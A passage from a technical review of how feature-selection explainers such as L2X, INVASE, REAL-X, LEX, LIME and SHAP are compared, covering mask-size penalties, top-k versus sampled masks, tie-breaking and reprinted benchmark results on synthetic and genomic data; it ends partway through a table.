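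Recent papers still use the older samplers. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses Xie and Ermon's procedure to choose which data points to label, and *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) uses the same sequence of softmaxes to learn sparsity patterns. *SMILE* (2026), a medical-diagnosis model with a built-in explainer, fixes k in advance, trains with a Concrete vector and treats the top k elements as the most informative.

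### Penalties on mask size

INVASE and REAL-X have no k. For each feature, the selector outputs a separate probability p_i, and an independent random draw decides whether the feature enters the mask. Training maximises

average log-probability of the true label − λ × average number of selected features.

With a penalty weight of λ, selecting a feature is worthwhile if it raises the log-probability of the true label by more than λ on average. The average number of selected features is the sum of the p_i, so the penalty's gradient can be computed exactly, and only the prediction term's gradient has to be estimated with REINFORCE or REBAR.

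Mask size varies even for a single input. If each of 11 features is selected with probability 5/11, masks have five features on average, but only 24% have exactly five. The variation shrinks as training pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

The value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing how the software scales the penalty. Jethani and colleagues write the penalty as λ times the number of selected features, and chose λ = 5 for REAL-X on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Guessing among ten equally common digits gives an average log-probability of −2.3, and perfect predictions give 0, so no mask can improve on guessing by more than 2.3 on average. With a penalty of 5 per pixel, the best mask would be empty. But REAL-X selected pixels along the digits, so the software probably applies λ to the share of features selected, not the number. With 784 pixels, the penalty would then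 be about 0.006 per pixel. Ellinson and colleagues include this scaling in their formula for Hide&Seek by dividing λ by the total number of features.

Jethani and colleagues also did not choose λ to make mask sizes equal. On the artificial data, they tried seven values of λ for the penalised methods and seven values of k for L2X, and kept the setting with the highest accuracy. On images, they chose the smallest masks that kept accuracy within 5% of that of a model that saw every feature. For chest X-rays, this gave λ = 2.5 for both REAL-X and INVASE, but two methods with the same λ can still select different shares of each image.

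Hide&Seek uses fractional masks, and its predictor receives a blend of each feature's real value and a random replacement. The penalty applies to the sum of the fractions, so ten half-selected features incur the same penalty as five fully selected ones. The penalty weight λ grows with the square of the elapsed training time, reaching a quarter of its final value at the halfway point, so that the network learns to predict before it learns to select fewer features. The selection rate can therefore depend on the training schedule as well as on the final value of λ.

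### The same λ, different selection rates

Senetaire and colleagues tested how λ affects the selection rate on the Switching Panels MNIST (SP-MNIST) data set. Each image places a handwritten digit beside a clothing picture, in random order, and the label is the digit. They trained LEX with independent draws for each pixel, REBAR gradients and ten values of λ from 0.01 to 100, and repeated this with different imputations.

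The selection rate varied with λ differently for each imputation, so the same λ gave masks of different sizes. This makes sense if λ is a penalty on each selected pixel, because how much a pixel helps the prediction depends on what the predictor would receive in its place. Comparing imputations at equal λ would therefore mix differences in selection quality with differences in mask size. Senetaire and colleagues give this as their reason for fixing the selection rate in their main experiments.

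They also point out that a sensible selection rate is easier to guess than a sensible λ. About 19% of the pixels in an MNIST image are lit, and the digit fills half of an SP-MNIST image, so a rate of about 10% should be enough, but no similar reasoning gives a value for λ.

The gradient estimator also affects the selection rate. With the penalty and the imputation held constant, REINFORCE, REBAR and a plain relaxation led to similar predictions and selections, but the relationship between λ and the selection rate differed among them. A value of λ tuned for one estimator may therefore give a different rate with another.

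In a separate comparison, Senetaire and colleagues ran L2X, INVASE and REAL-X in their original set-ups on SP-MNIST. INVASE selected very few pixels even with the penalty weight λ close to zero, which made it difficult to compare with the others at the same rate. The penalty is unlikely to be the main cause. If λ applies to the share of pixels selected, the penalty for keeping the whole image is only 0.1 at λ = 0.1, the lowest value listed. A more likely cause is that INVASE's masks encoded the answer in the positions of the selected pixels, which takes few pixels whatever the value of λ. Senetaire and colleagues suspect this of all three methods, because the methods' accuracy did not fall as the selection rate fell.

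### Bringing a penalised selector to a chosen rate

One option is to train a selector at many values of λ and keep the one whose average selection rate is closest to the target. This leaves the method as its developers designed it, but it takes many training runs, and the INVASE result shows that some rates may be unreachable. It also equalises only the average rate. On S1, a penalised selector could select three features when x11 is negative and five when it is positive, averaging four, and achieve a TPR of 1 and an FDR of 0. A method that must always select four features can achieve at best a TPR of 0.90 and an FDR of 0.13. The penalised selector would score better partly because it can vary its mask size.

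Another approach is to build the target into the training objective, for example by raising λ whenever the average rate is above the target and lowering it whenever the rate is below. A single run may then be enough. *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling* mentions a related technique, a loss term that limits the subset size. The selector keeps its advantage on S1 if the target applies to the average over the whole data set, but loses it if the target applies to each input separately. Even then, individual masks vary in size. With 1,568 pixels that each have a selection probability of 0.1, the average mask has 157 pixels and the standard deviation is 12. The variation matters more on small inputs. With 11 features and an average of five selected, the standard deviation can be as high as 1.7.

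The simplest way is to rank the features by their probabilities after training and keep the top k. Every mask then has exactly k features, and one trained selector works for every k. However, the probabilities were not trained for ranking. A penalised selector learns whether each feature is useful enough to outweigh its penalty, and this does little to rank features that are all clearly above that threshold or all clearly below it.

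Keeping the k features with the highest probabilities can go wrong. Suppose that on S1, x11 is negative and a well-trained selector gives x1, x2 and x11 probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99. At k = 2, the mask contains x1 and x11. But x1 carries no information about the label without x2, so this pair predicts no better than x11 alone. At k = 5, the mask has to include two of the eight irrelevant features, and tiny differences between probabilities near zero determine which ones. That choice does no harm on S1, because all eight are equally irrelevant. On real data, a penalised selector may have learned to drop a feature because it duplicates one already selected, and the ranking then doesn't distinguish the duplicate from noise.

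Ranking also creates a mismatch between training and testing. INVASE's predictor learns from the masks that its selector produces during training. If these contain about 3% of an image and the evaluator extends them to 10%, the predictor receives masks unlike those it was trained on, so its accuracy is a poor measure of the selection's quality. REAL-X has less of this problem because its predictor trains on random masks. However, these contain half of the features on average, so for a large image a 10% mask is also very different from the training masks. The TPR and FDR do not use the predictor, so the mismatch affects them only through what the selector has learned.

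LEX's fixed-rate sampler avoids these distortions but requires more training. On each artificial data set, Senetaire and colleagues used eight mask sizes and five generated versions of the data, so they had to train 40 models for every imputation they tested.

### Sampled masks and top-k masks

An evaluator can score a trained selector by sampling masks from it or by taking the k features with the highest probabilities, and the results can differ considerably. Suppose k = 1 and the selector gives the one relevant feature a probability of 0.7. Sampled masks contain that feature 70% of the time, so the average true positive rate is 0.7. The top-k mask always contains it, so the true positive rate is 1.

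Top-k scoring can also make a selector look worse. If the relevant feature has a probability of 0.4 and an irrelevant one has 0.6, sampling gives a TPR of 0.4 and top-k gives 0. Sampling gives partial credit for probability on the relevant features, while top-k scoring depends only on how the features rank.

The gap persists at larger mask sizes. In the earlier example with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, suppose the last two features are the relevant ones. The top-k mask for k = 2 contains both. Masks sampled without replacement contain both only 37% of the time, and their average TPR is 0.66. Averaging over 100 sampled masks, as Senetaire and colleagues do, makes the estimate more precise but does not close the gap.

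When a selector draws each feature independently, even the mask size depends on the scoring rule. The most probable mask contains every feature with a selection probability above 0.5. If ten features each have a probability of 0.4, sampled masks contain four features on average, but the most probable mask is empty. For penalised selectors, the most probable mask and the top-k mask can therefore differ, and a paper needs to specify which one it scores.

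Peng and colleagues show that sampling and top-k selection are two ends of a range. Their sampler can correlate the random noise across features. With independent noise, it draws features without replacement, as Xie and Ermon's does. When all features share the same noise, it always returns the k features with the highest weights. A setting controls the strength of the correlation, and so how much a sampled mask can differ from the top-k mask.

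The training objective may also affect how random the masks remain. LEX averages the predictor's probabilities over ten sampled masks and then takes the logarithm, while L2X, INVASE and REAL-X take the logarithm for each mask separately. If one mask gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, LEX's objective is log 0.5 = −0.69, whereas the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. An occasional bad mask therefore lowers LEX's objective less, so training pushes its selector less strongly towards a single mask. If this leaves LEX's masks more random, sampling will lower its scores more than those of the other methods.

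Senetaire and colleagues score LEX on sampled masks but select the highest-scoring features for LIME and SHAP. If LEX's selector ranks the right features first but spreads its probability too widely, it will score lower than an attribution method with the same ranking. The comparison would then underestimate LEX's lead over LIME and SHAP. Sampled masks are the natural choice for judging the model as trained, because its predictions average over them, but a user who sees one explanation per input would normally see the top-k mask. Scoring a selector both ways would show whether it ranks the wrong features first or has the right ranking but spreads its probability too widely.

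## How LIME and SHAP scores are turned into masks of the same size

LIME and SHAP assign scores and leave the choice of a mask to whoever runs the comparison. Senetaire and colleagues apply one procedure to all the scoring methods that they compare with LEX:

1. Compute a score for every feature of the input.
2. Take the absolute value of each score.
3. Multiply the selection rate r by the number of features D, and round to get the mask size k.
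4. Sort the features by score and select from the top until the mask contains k.
5. If several features tie for the last places, choose among them at random.

The methods differ only in the first step. The table shows what each method scores on SP-MNIST, whose images show a digit beside a piece of clothing.

| Method | Score | Unit that receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Coefficient in the local regression | Superpixel |
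| SHAP | Shapley value estimated by DeepExplainer | Pixel |
| FastSHAP | Shapley value predicted by a network | Pixel |
| SENN | Coefficient in the model's own weighted sum | Pixel |

DeepExplainer is the SHAP software's function for neural networks. It compares the model's output on this input with its output on a set of background inputs, and traces the difference back through the layers to the pixels. Senetaire and colleagues use the validation images as the background. FastSHAP trains a network to output approximate Shapley values in one pass. It is amortised, like a selector, but it returns scores, which must be converted to a mask in the same way.

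A self-explaining neural network (SENN) predicts with a weighted sum of the features, Σ θ_j(x)·x_j, in which a network computes the weights θ_j(x) for each input. Senetaire and colleagues rank the features by |θ_j(x)|. They point out that the number of selected features is not part of the SENN model and is used only for the evaluation. The same is true of LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP as they use them. A LEX selector trained at k = 5 learns which five features predict well together, which SENN is not trained to do.

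SENN's weights can also be zero for relevant features. In the first case of S1, the log-odds of the label are −x1·x2. SENN can reproduce this with a weight of −x2 on x1 and zero on everything else. Then x2 and x11 both score zero, although x2 sets the weight on x1 and x11 determines that this case applies. Senetaire and colleagues describe this problem for x11, noting that SENN's weights can depend on it without giving it any weight of its own, so the mask may leave it out.

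### Signed and absolute scores

A selector's mask can include a feature that counts against the predicted label as easily as one that supports it, and it doesn't record which is which. Absolute scores also treat the two kinds alike. Signed scores are suited to showing which features support a class. For their image examples, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin display the superpixels with positive weights for a class, which helps a reader see why the model might predict it.

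Ranking features by signed score can do badly on a benchmark because it can place relevant features below irrelevant ones. For example, an S1 input with x11 negative, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 has a 0.12 probability of label 1. The exact Shapley values of x1 and x2 for label 1 are negative because the two features together lower that probability. The features x7 to x10 never affect the label and score exactly zero. A signed ranking therefore places x1 and x2 below these four features, while a ranking by absolute value places x1 and x2 above them. Explaining label 0 instead would make the scores of x1 and x2 positive, but it would push any feature that favours label 1 towards the bottom.

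When an evaluator ranks features over a whole data set, the ranking can depend on whether the evaluator takes absolute values before or after averaging the scores. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, score genetic variants for about 33,000 people and average the absolute scores of each variant. If a variant raises the predicted height by 0.2 for half of the people and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest, its average absolute score is 0.2. Averaging first would give zero.

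### The class whose score is used

A classifier has one output per class, so LIME and SHAP can produce a different list of scores for each. With two classes, it makes no difference which class's scores are used once their absolute values are taken, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount.

With ten digits, the ranking of patches can depend on which digit is explained. Suppose patch A has a Shapley value of 0.02 for "4", 0.10 for "9" and −0.12 for "7", and patch B has 0.06, −0.03 and −0.03. Patch B ranks above patch A in an explanation of "4" but below it in an explanation of "9".

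Senetaire and colleagues do not say which class they explained when they describe the procedure. The most natural candidates are the predicted class and the true class. Their SP-MNIST classifier was right about 97% of the time, so choosing between these two could change the masks of only about 3% of images. Explaining one fixed digit for every image, or adding up the absolute scores over all ten digits, could change many more.

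### Superpixels and ties

An SP-MNIST image has 28 × 56 = 1,568 pixels, which LIME scores in groups. Senetaire and colleagues first divide each image into superpixels with Quickshift, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar brightness. Their settings give an average of 25 superpixels per image, or about 63 pixels each. They then give every pixel the absolute value of its superpixel's coefficient, so each pixel has the same score as about 62 others.

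At a selection rate of 10%, the mask contains 157 pixels. The two highest-scoring superpixels supply 126 of them, and the other 31 are a random half of the pixels in the third. If the first two superpixels lie in the digit's panel and the third lies in the clothing panel, the FDR is 31/157 = 0.20. If only the first lies in the clothing panel, the FDR is 63/157 = 0.40.

With superpixels of equal size that each lie wholly in one panel, LIME's FDR on a single image can take only six values: 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 1. A method that scores pixels separately can have any number of wrong pixels from 0 to 157. Selecting whole superpixels also makes the FDR vary more. Three superpixels chosen at random have an average FDR of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.30, compared with about 0.04 for 157 randomly chosen pixels. The extra noise nearly averages out over a test set of 10,000 images,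 but a handful of example images gives a poor estimate of LIME's FDR.

The random choice within the third superpixel doesn't change the number of wrong pixels here, because all its pixels are in the same panel. If half its pixels were in each panel, the number of wrong pixels would vary by about two from one draw to the next, or roughly one percentage point of FDR. An evaluator can remove this noise by using the expected number of wrong pixels from the tied superpixel, which is 31 times its share of irrelevant pixels.

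Breaking ties by position, as sorting software often does by default, would be worse. If a useless method gives all 11 features of S1 a score of zero and the software keeps the first five, the mask is always x1 to x5. That mask has an average TPR of 0.63 and an FDR of 0.50, compared with 0.45 and 0.64 for random masks of five features. The method would look better than random only because the benchmark's relevant features come early in the list.

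Tied scores affect a mask only when the tie falls at the cutoff between selected and unselected pixels. DeepExplainer gives a score of zero to any pixel that has the same value in the input and in every background image, and an image may contain many such pixels. None of these pixels enters a 10% mask as long as at least 157 others have non-zero scores.

Copying the whole coefficient to each pixel also favours large superpixels, which tend to have larger coefficients because hiding them removes more of the image. For example, if a superpixel of 100 pixels has a coefficient of 0.30 and one of 20 pixels has 0.20, the large one ranks first, although the small one's coefficient is over three times as large per pixel. A mask of 100 pixels would then contain none of the small one. Dividing each coefficient by the size of its superpixel would reverse the order. Neither rule is clearly right, since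 LIME measures the effect of hiding the whole superpixel and not the effect of each pixel inside it.

LEX's selector for SP-MNIST outputs a separate value for each pixel, so it can follow the strokes of a digit, which LIME cannot do. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, Senetaire and colleagues use a coarser selector to reduce the number of possible masks. They divide each image of 128 × 128 pixels into 1,024 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, and the selector keeps or drops whole blocks. A 10% mask contains 102 blocks, so one wrong block adds only about one percentage point to the FDR, whereas one wrong superpixel on SP-MNIST can add 40 points.

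Part of any gap between LIME and a selector on images may therefore come from their difference in resolution. Running LIME on single pixels would remove this difference, but a regression with 1,568 coefficients needs far more altered images than one with 25. Coarsening the other methods takes less computation. The evaluator can average the SHAP scores or the selection probabilities within each of LIME's superpixels and then rank the superpixels for every method. Any remaining gap can't be due to the size of the units.

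### LIME's own limit on features

LIME can also restrict the number of features itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin first choose K components with the lasso and then fit the coefficients on those K alone. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, the LIME software has a different default. To select up to six features, it uses forward selection, which starts with none and adds the most helpful one at each step. To select more than six, it fits all the coefficients with ridge regression, which shrinks them without setting them to zero, and keeps the top K.

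A limited fit and a full fit can lead to different masks. Suppose a model's output is a sum over three words with weights 0.30, −0.35 and 0.25. A full fit recovers these weights, so the second word has the largest absolute score. But the sampler for text hides a random number of words at a time, which makes words tend to disappear together. Each of the other words is present in two thirds of the samples that keep the second word, and in only one third of those that hide it. The output with the second word present is therefore lower by 0.35 because of the word itself, but higher by (0.30 + 0.25)/3 = 0.18 because of its companions. The net difference is −0.17. For the first word the same calculation gives 0.27, so forward selection limited to one word picks the first. (The calculation leaves out the extra weight that LIME gives to samples close to the original.)

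If the limit is below the size of the mask, the remaining pixels are chosen at random. For example, if LIME returns only two superpixels and the mask needs 157 pixels, the last 31 places go to pixels with no coefficient. These are all tied at zero, so the tie-break picks them at random from the rest of the image. Even if both superpixels are in the digit's panel, about 17 of the 31 will fall in the other panel, giving an FDR of 0.11 that comes from the tie-break rather than LIME's ranking. Fitting every coefficient once and cutting the list afterwards is safer for comparing methods at several selection rates.

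### What the cut discards

Once the features are ranked, the sizes of their scores no longer affect the mask. At k = 2, the scores 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and 0 give the same mask as 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, although the first two features hold 99% of the total in the first list and 70% in the second. At k = 3, both masks include the third feature. If that feature is irrelevant, it counts as one false positive in each mask, even though its score in the first list is only 0.01.

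The cut can also magnify small errors in the scores. LIME's coefficients depend on which altered inputs it samples. Suppose a relevant feature has a true coefficient of 0.101, an irrelevant one has 0.099, and each estimate has an independent random error of about 0.01. The irrelevant feature then ranks higher in about 44% of runs. If the mask has room for only one of the two, the TPR changes from run to run even though the scores barely change. Averaging the coefficients over repeated LIME runs before ranking would reduce this variation.

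As with a selector's probabilities, the k highest-scoring features need not form the best subset of size k. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* tests this on 500 film-review sentences short enough for a computer to try every allowed subset of words. When the model was given only the words that LIME ranked highest, its confidence in its original prediction fell by 1.98 percentage points on average. With the best subsets, it rose by 0.91 points. Removing LIME's words lowered the confidence by 52.4 points, and removing the best subsets lowered it by 56.3.

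The shortfall is modest, and it could come from errors in LIME's scores as well as from ranking words one at a time. The test measures how words affect the model, not whether they match a known relevant set. The search also had an advantage because it directly optimised the quantity being tested.

A search has to start again for each mask size, while a single ranking can be used for every size. In the same experiments, LIME used 996 runs of the model to produce one ranking and then one run to evaluate each of four mask sizes. When the search methods were also limited to 1,000 runs in total, or 250 per size, they did significantly better in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME did significantly better in eight.

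### Equal thresholds give unequal masks

An evaluator could instead keep every feature whose absolute score exceeds a shared threshold, but LIME and SHAP scores are on different scales. In the invented example below, features a, b and c are relevant, and the SHAP scores are about 0.4 times the LIME scores.

| Feature | LIME score | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| a (relevant) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| b (relevant) | −0.30 | −0.12 |
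| c (relevant) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| d | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| e | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| f | 0.02 | 0.01 |

LIME and SHAP rank the features identically here, and at k = 3 both masks are perfect. A threshold of 0.10 makes the methods look different because it produces masks of different sizes. LIME keeps four features, with a TPR of 1 and an FDR of 0.25, while SHAP keeps two, with a TPR of 0.67 and an FDR of 0.

Rescaling each list so that its absolute scores add up to 1 would fix this example, because the lists differ only in scale. It would not help if one method concentrated its scores on a single feature and the other spread them out. A threshold also doesn't keep the mask size constant within one method, since an input with a prediction close to the average may have no SHAP score above 0.10 and get an empty mask.

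Zero is not a natural threshold either. On S1, x3 to x6 usually have non-zero exact Shapley values even when x11 is negative and these features have no effect on the label. In half of the orders of revealing the features, x3 is revealed before x11, when the second formula may still apply, so revealing x3 changes the expected output. Keeping every feature with a non-zero score would therefore select seven features, although only three are relevant by the benchmark's definition.

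A common threshold makes sense for some selectors. Peng and colleagues describe one sampler for masks of varying size and another for masks of exactly k features. The first adds random noise to each feature's learned score, maps the result to the range from 0 to 1 and rounds it, so the threshold is 0.5 for every feature. This threshold keeps each feature with exactly the probability that the selector assigned to it. The second sampler uses no threshold and keeps the k largest values. LIME and SHAP scores have no equivalent threshold, so evaluators use the second rule for them.

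### Fixed fractions in genomics

Genetic data sets have so many features that researchers tend to state the size of the selection as a fraction. Reynolds and Pan trained neural networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. To create features with a known effect, they added 400 artificial variants, 100 for each of four types of effect, and counted how many appeared among the top 1% of scores. The top 1% is a mask of more than 5,000 variants, and a random mask of that size would contain about 1% of the artificial variants.

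At this cut-off, SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over noisy copies of the input, raised average recall (the TPR for the artificial variants) by about 0.16 and precision by about 0.06. Precision is normally proportional to recall when the mask size is fixed, but not here, because Reynolds and Pan measured precision on a different network, for which they had paired every real variant with a decoy that has no link to height. They had to estimate precision this way because many real variants also influence height, and nobody has a complete list of them.

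The preprint *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection Across Simulations*, by Meng, Sun and colleagues, compares scoring methods with selectors at a fixed fraction of features. The scoring methods include LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. The selectors, CancelOut, EAR-FS and GRACES, choose features while training a network. Unlike L2X and LEX, these selectors are judged here on one selection for the whole data set. The simulated data have either 26,000 gene-expression features or 350,000 single-letter variations in DNA (SNPs), with 1,000 or 5,000 cases. The outcome depends on 20, 100 or 500 causal features, through relationships that range from linear effects to interactions.

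The main cut-off is the top 20 per mille, or 2%, which gives a random selection an expected recall of 2% on both kinds of data. The masks themselves differ greatly in size, and so does the lowest FDR that a perfect ranking could reach:

| Data | Mask size at 20 per mille | 20 causal features | 100 causal features | 500 causal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 520 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
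| SNPs | 7,000 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.93 |

Recall is the sensible measure here because every mask is large enough to hold all the causal features, so a perfect ranking always scores 100%. The FDR would mostly reflect how far the mask size exceeds the number of causal features. Meng and colleagues also vary the cut-off, from 1 to 20 per mille with 20 causal features and from 1 to 100 per mille with 500. At 1 per mille, a gene-expression mask contains 26 features. It can hold all 20 causal features but at most 5.2% of the 500, so low recall with 500 causal features may only mean that the mask is too small.

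Meng and colleagues conclude that EAR-FS and GRACES perform best overall, and that post-hoc methods are more useful for interpreting and checking models than for choosing subsets. They base this partly on real data without known causal features, where they select 100 features and measure how well a model predicts from them.

The SNP results do not compare all the methods on equal terms. LIME is missing because running it on 350,000 features took too much computation. Ranking the full 7,000 features with GRACES also took too much, so its masks at the 20 per mille mark are smaller than the others. Extending a ranking can add causal features but never remove any, so the smaller masks could explain a lower recall for GRACES on the SNP data, but not a higher one.

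## Letting the mask size vary

A common selection rate gives every input a mask of the same size, although some inputs may need more features than others. Yoon et al. designed INVASE to choose a different number of features for each input, and they describe the inability to do this as a key limitation of earlier methods. In S1, three features are relevant in one case and five in the other, so a single mask size can't match both.

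### The cost of a fixed size on S1

With k fixed at 4, even a perfect selector has to add an irrelevant feature when x11 is negative and leave out a relevant one when it is positive.

| Selector | x11 negative (s = 3) | x11 positive (s = 5) | Average size | Average TPR | Average FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying size | 3 correct, 0 wrong | 5 correct, 0 wrong | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed at 4 | 3 correct, 1 wrong | 4 correct, 0 wrong | 4 | 0.90 | 0.125 |

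Both selectors rank the features perfectly and have an average selection rate of 4/11. A comparison at equal average rates would still show the first with a TPR ten points higher and an FDR 12.5 points lower. This gap grows with the spread in s. If half of the inputs had one relevant feature and half had nine, a perfect selector with k fixed at 5 would have a TPR of 0.78 and an FDR of 0.40.

A fixed mask size is an advantage when s is the same for every input, as on S3. Setting k = 5 on S3 gives the method the correct number of features, which a selector of varying size has to infer. Suppose such a selector ranks the features perfectly but selects four on half of the inputs and six on the rest. It averages five features, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FDR of 0.08, while a fixed-size selector with the same ranking has a TPR of 1 and an FDR of 0.

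### INVASE's benchmark

Yoon et al. tested INVASE on the data sets Syn1 to Syn6. Syn4 to Syn6 are the same as S1 to S3. The results below are TPR / FDR in percent, as reprinted by Peng and colleagues from the INVASE paper. The last column gives the best possible result at the mask size that L2X apparently had.

| Data set | INVASE | L2X | SHAP | LIME | Best at fixed k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 60.4 / 39.6 | 13.8 / 86.2 | 100 / 0 |
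| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93.3 / 6.7 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 90.9 / 9.1 | 98.1 / 1.9 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn4 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 65.2 / 31.9 | 40.7 / 49.4 | 90 / 12.5 |
| Syn5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 62.9 / 33.7 | 41.1 / 50.6 | 90 / 12.5 |
| Syn6 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 71.2 / 28.8 | 50.5 / 49.5 | 100 / 0 |

On Syn1, Syn2, Syn3 and Syn6, where s is constant, the TPR and FDR of L2X, SHAP and LIME add up to 100%. Their masks therefore had as many features as the relevant set, which has two features on Syn1, four on Syn2 and Syn3, and five on Syn6.

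Finding the mask size k on Syn4 takes a little more algebra. Let a and b be L2X's average number of correct selections when x11 is negative and positive. There are three relevant features in the first case and five in the second, so a can be at most 3 and b at most 5. A TPR of 79.5% means that a/3 + b/5 = 1.59, and an FDR of 21.8% means that a + b = 2k × 0.782. With k = 4, a = 2.5 and b = 3.7, which is possible. With k = 3, a would have to be 4.9, and with k = 5, b would have to be 7.6, so both are impossible. If L2X used one mask size throughout, it was therefore four. The same calculation gives four for SHAP on Syn4 and for both methods on Syn5.

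LIME probably selected four features on Syn4 as well. If so, it did almost exactly as well as a constant mask of x3 to x6, which has a TPR of 40% and an FDR of 50%.

Later papers that use the same data sets give L2X different mask sizes:

| Source | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE results (inferred) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Jethani and colleagues | – | – | – | 4 | 4 | 5 |
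| *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ellinson and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Jethani and colleagues report a TPR of 78.5% and an FDR of 22.0% for L2X on Syn4, very close to the INVASE paper's figures at the same mask size. Ellinson and colleagues report a TPR of 44% and an FDR of 65% with a mask one feature larger. Adding a feature to a ranking's mask cannot lower its TPR, so mask size does not explain why L2X did so much worse in their experiment.

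Only Syn4 and Syn5 test the claim that INVASE adapts its mask size to the input, since within each of the other four data sets every input has the same number of relevant features. On Syn4, the rates show that INVASE did adapt its mask size. It found nearly every relevant feature, so its masks must almost always have held at least five features when x11 was positive. If they had also been that large when x11 was negative, the FDR would have been at least about 20%, but it was 10.3%.

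Adapting the mask size accounts for a good part of INVASE's lead on Syn4. L2X had a TPR 20 points below INVASE's, but a perfect ranking with four features always selected would still have been ten points below. INVASE's FDR of 10.3% is barely better than the 12.5% of that perfect ranking. The average selection rates also differed, since INVASE's figures imply an average of about 4.4 to 4.7 features per mask rather than four, assuming that its masks varied little in size within each case.

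On Syn5, a perfect ranking with k = 4 would have had a higher TPR than INVASE (90% against 84.8%) but also a higher FDR (12.5% against 1.1%). Syn6 is a cleaner test of feature choice, because L2X selected exactly as many features as were relevant. INVASE's TPR was still seven points higher than L2X's, and its FDR was nine points lower. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* also lists a TPR of 90.1% and an FDR of 7.4% as INVASE's published result on Syn6, so at least those two figures appear in more than one reprint.

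### Missed features and empty places

Missing a relevant feature raises the FDR of a fixed-size method more than that of INVASE. Suppose that on Syn6 both leave out x11 and find the other four relevant features. Both then have a TPR of 0.80. INVASE can stop at those four, with an FDR of 0, but a method with k = 5 has to select an irrelevant fifth feature, so its FDR is 0.20.

Ellinson and colleagues found that omitting x11 explained nearly all of INVASE's misses in their own runs. INVASE's TPRs on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 rose from 90%, 83% and 90% to 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.9% when they added x11 to every mask that lacked it. They describe the FDR as unchanged, but it would fall slightly because the masks grow while the number of wrong selections stays the same.

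A selector of varying size can also lower its TPR by leaving out features that hardly matter. The papers give different formulas for Syn3. In the version of Peng and colleagues, one term is −10 sin(2·x7), which is about −10 when x7 is 0.8. The features x8 to x10 can rarely outweigh that, so they add little to the prediction for such an input, and a selector that is penalized for each feature may do better by dropping them. In the version of Ellinson and colleagues, the term is −10 sin(0.2·x7), which is about −1.6 at the same point. The benchmark counts all four features as relevant in both versions. INVASE is penalized for including the weak ones, while a method with k = 4 is not, which could explain INVASE's TPR of 92.0% on Syn3.

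The rerun in *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) gave INVASE perfect scores on Syn3. The paper also introduces IC-INVASE, a variant that can apply its selection step several times. Further rounds lowered the FDR but also slightly lowered the TPR.

A selector that can choose its mask size may also produce very large masks. Peng and colleagues ran INVASE on a version of Syn4 with 100 correlated features, where it had a TPR of 62.5% and an FDR of 87.3%. If its masks were all of similar size, each held roughly 17 to 23 features, of which two or three were correct on average.

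### Fairer comparisons between fixed and varying masks

A curve over many mask sizes shows how much a result depends on the size chosen. A selector whose mask size varies can be plotted as a point at its average mask size, or as a curve if the evaluator trains it with several penalties. Its best possible curve differs from that of a fixed-size method. On S1, both can reach a TPR of 0.80 with an average of three features, but with an average of two, the highest possible TPR is 0.60 for varying masks and 0.53 for fixed ones. The varying selector can do better because it can select three features for inputs with a small relevant set, where each correct selection adds more to the TPR, and one feature for the others.

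The evaluator can instead set k to the true s for each input, so that every method selects three features when x11 is negative and five when it is positive. A perfect ranking then has a TPR of 1, and TPR and FDR add up to 1 on every input, so only one of them needs to be reported. But a user who doesn't know which features are relevant doesn't know how many there are either. Because the evaluator supplies that number, this test measures only how well a method ranks features, not whether a selector can find the right number to select.

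A third approach lets the selector choose the mask size for each input and gives LIME and SHAP masks of the same size. If a selector picks three features for one patient and seven for another, LIME's masks for those patients contain its top three and its top seven. No method then gains from selecting more features than another on any input. The drawback is that the LIME and SHAP results depend partly on how well the selector chooses sizes. On S1, a selector that always chooses the right size raises LIME's highest possible TPR from 0.90 to 1. The expected TPR of random masks stays at 0.36, so only methods with some ability to rank features benefit. A study with several selectors also needs a separate set of LIME masks for each.

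*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* describes a selector that combines a maximum number of features with a penalty. On Syn1, where two features matter, the selector could choose up to four, and the penalty led it to drop the irrelevant ones. Setting the same maximum for every method would stop any of them from gaining an advantage from very large masks, while still allowing small ones.

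### Scores that need no mask size

Rank-based scores don't require choosing k for the evaluation. In the L2X paper, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on each of four artificial data sets with ten features, then compared L2X with LIME, Kernel SHAP and three methods that trace the output back through the network (DeepLIFT, Saliency and Taylor). For each input, they ranked all ten features and took the median rank of the relevant ones. A random ranking has an expected median rank of 5.5.

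| Data set | Relevant features | Perfect median rank | Result over 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (product of two features) | 2 | 1.5 | DeepLIFT, SHAP and L2X did best |
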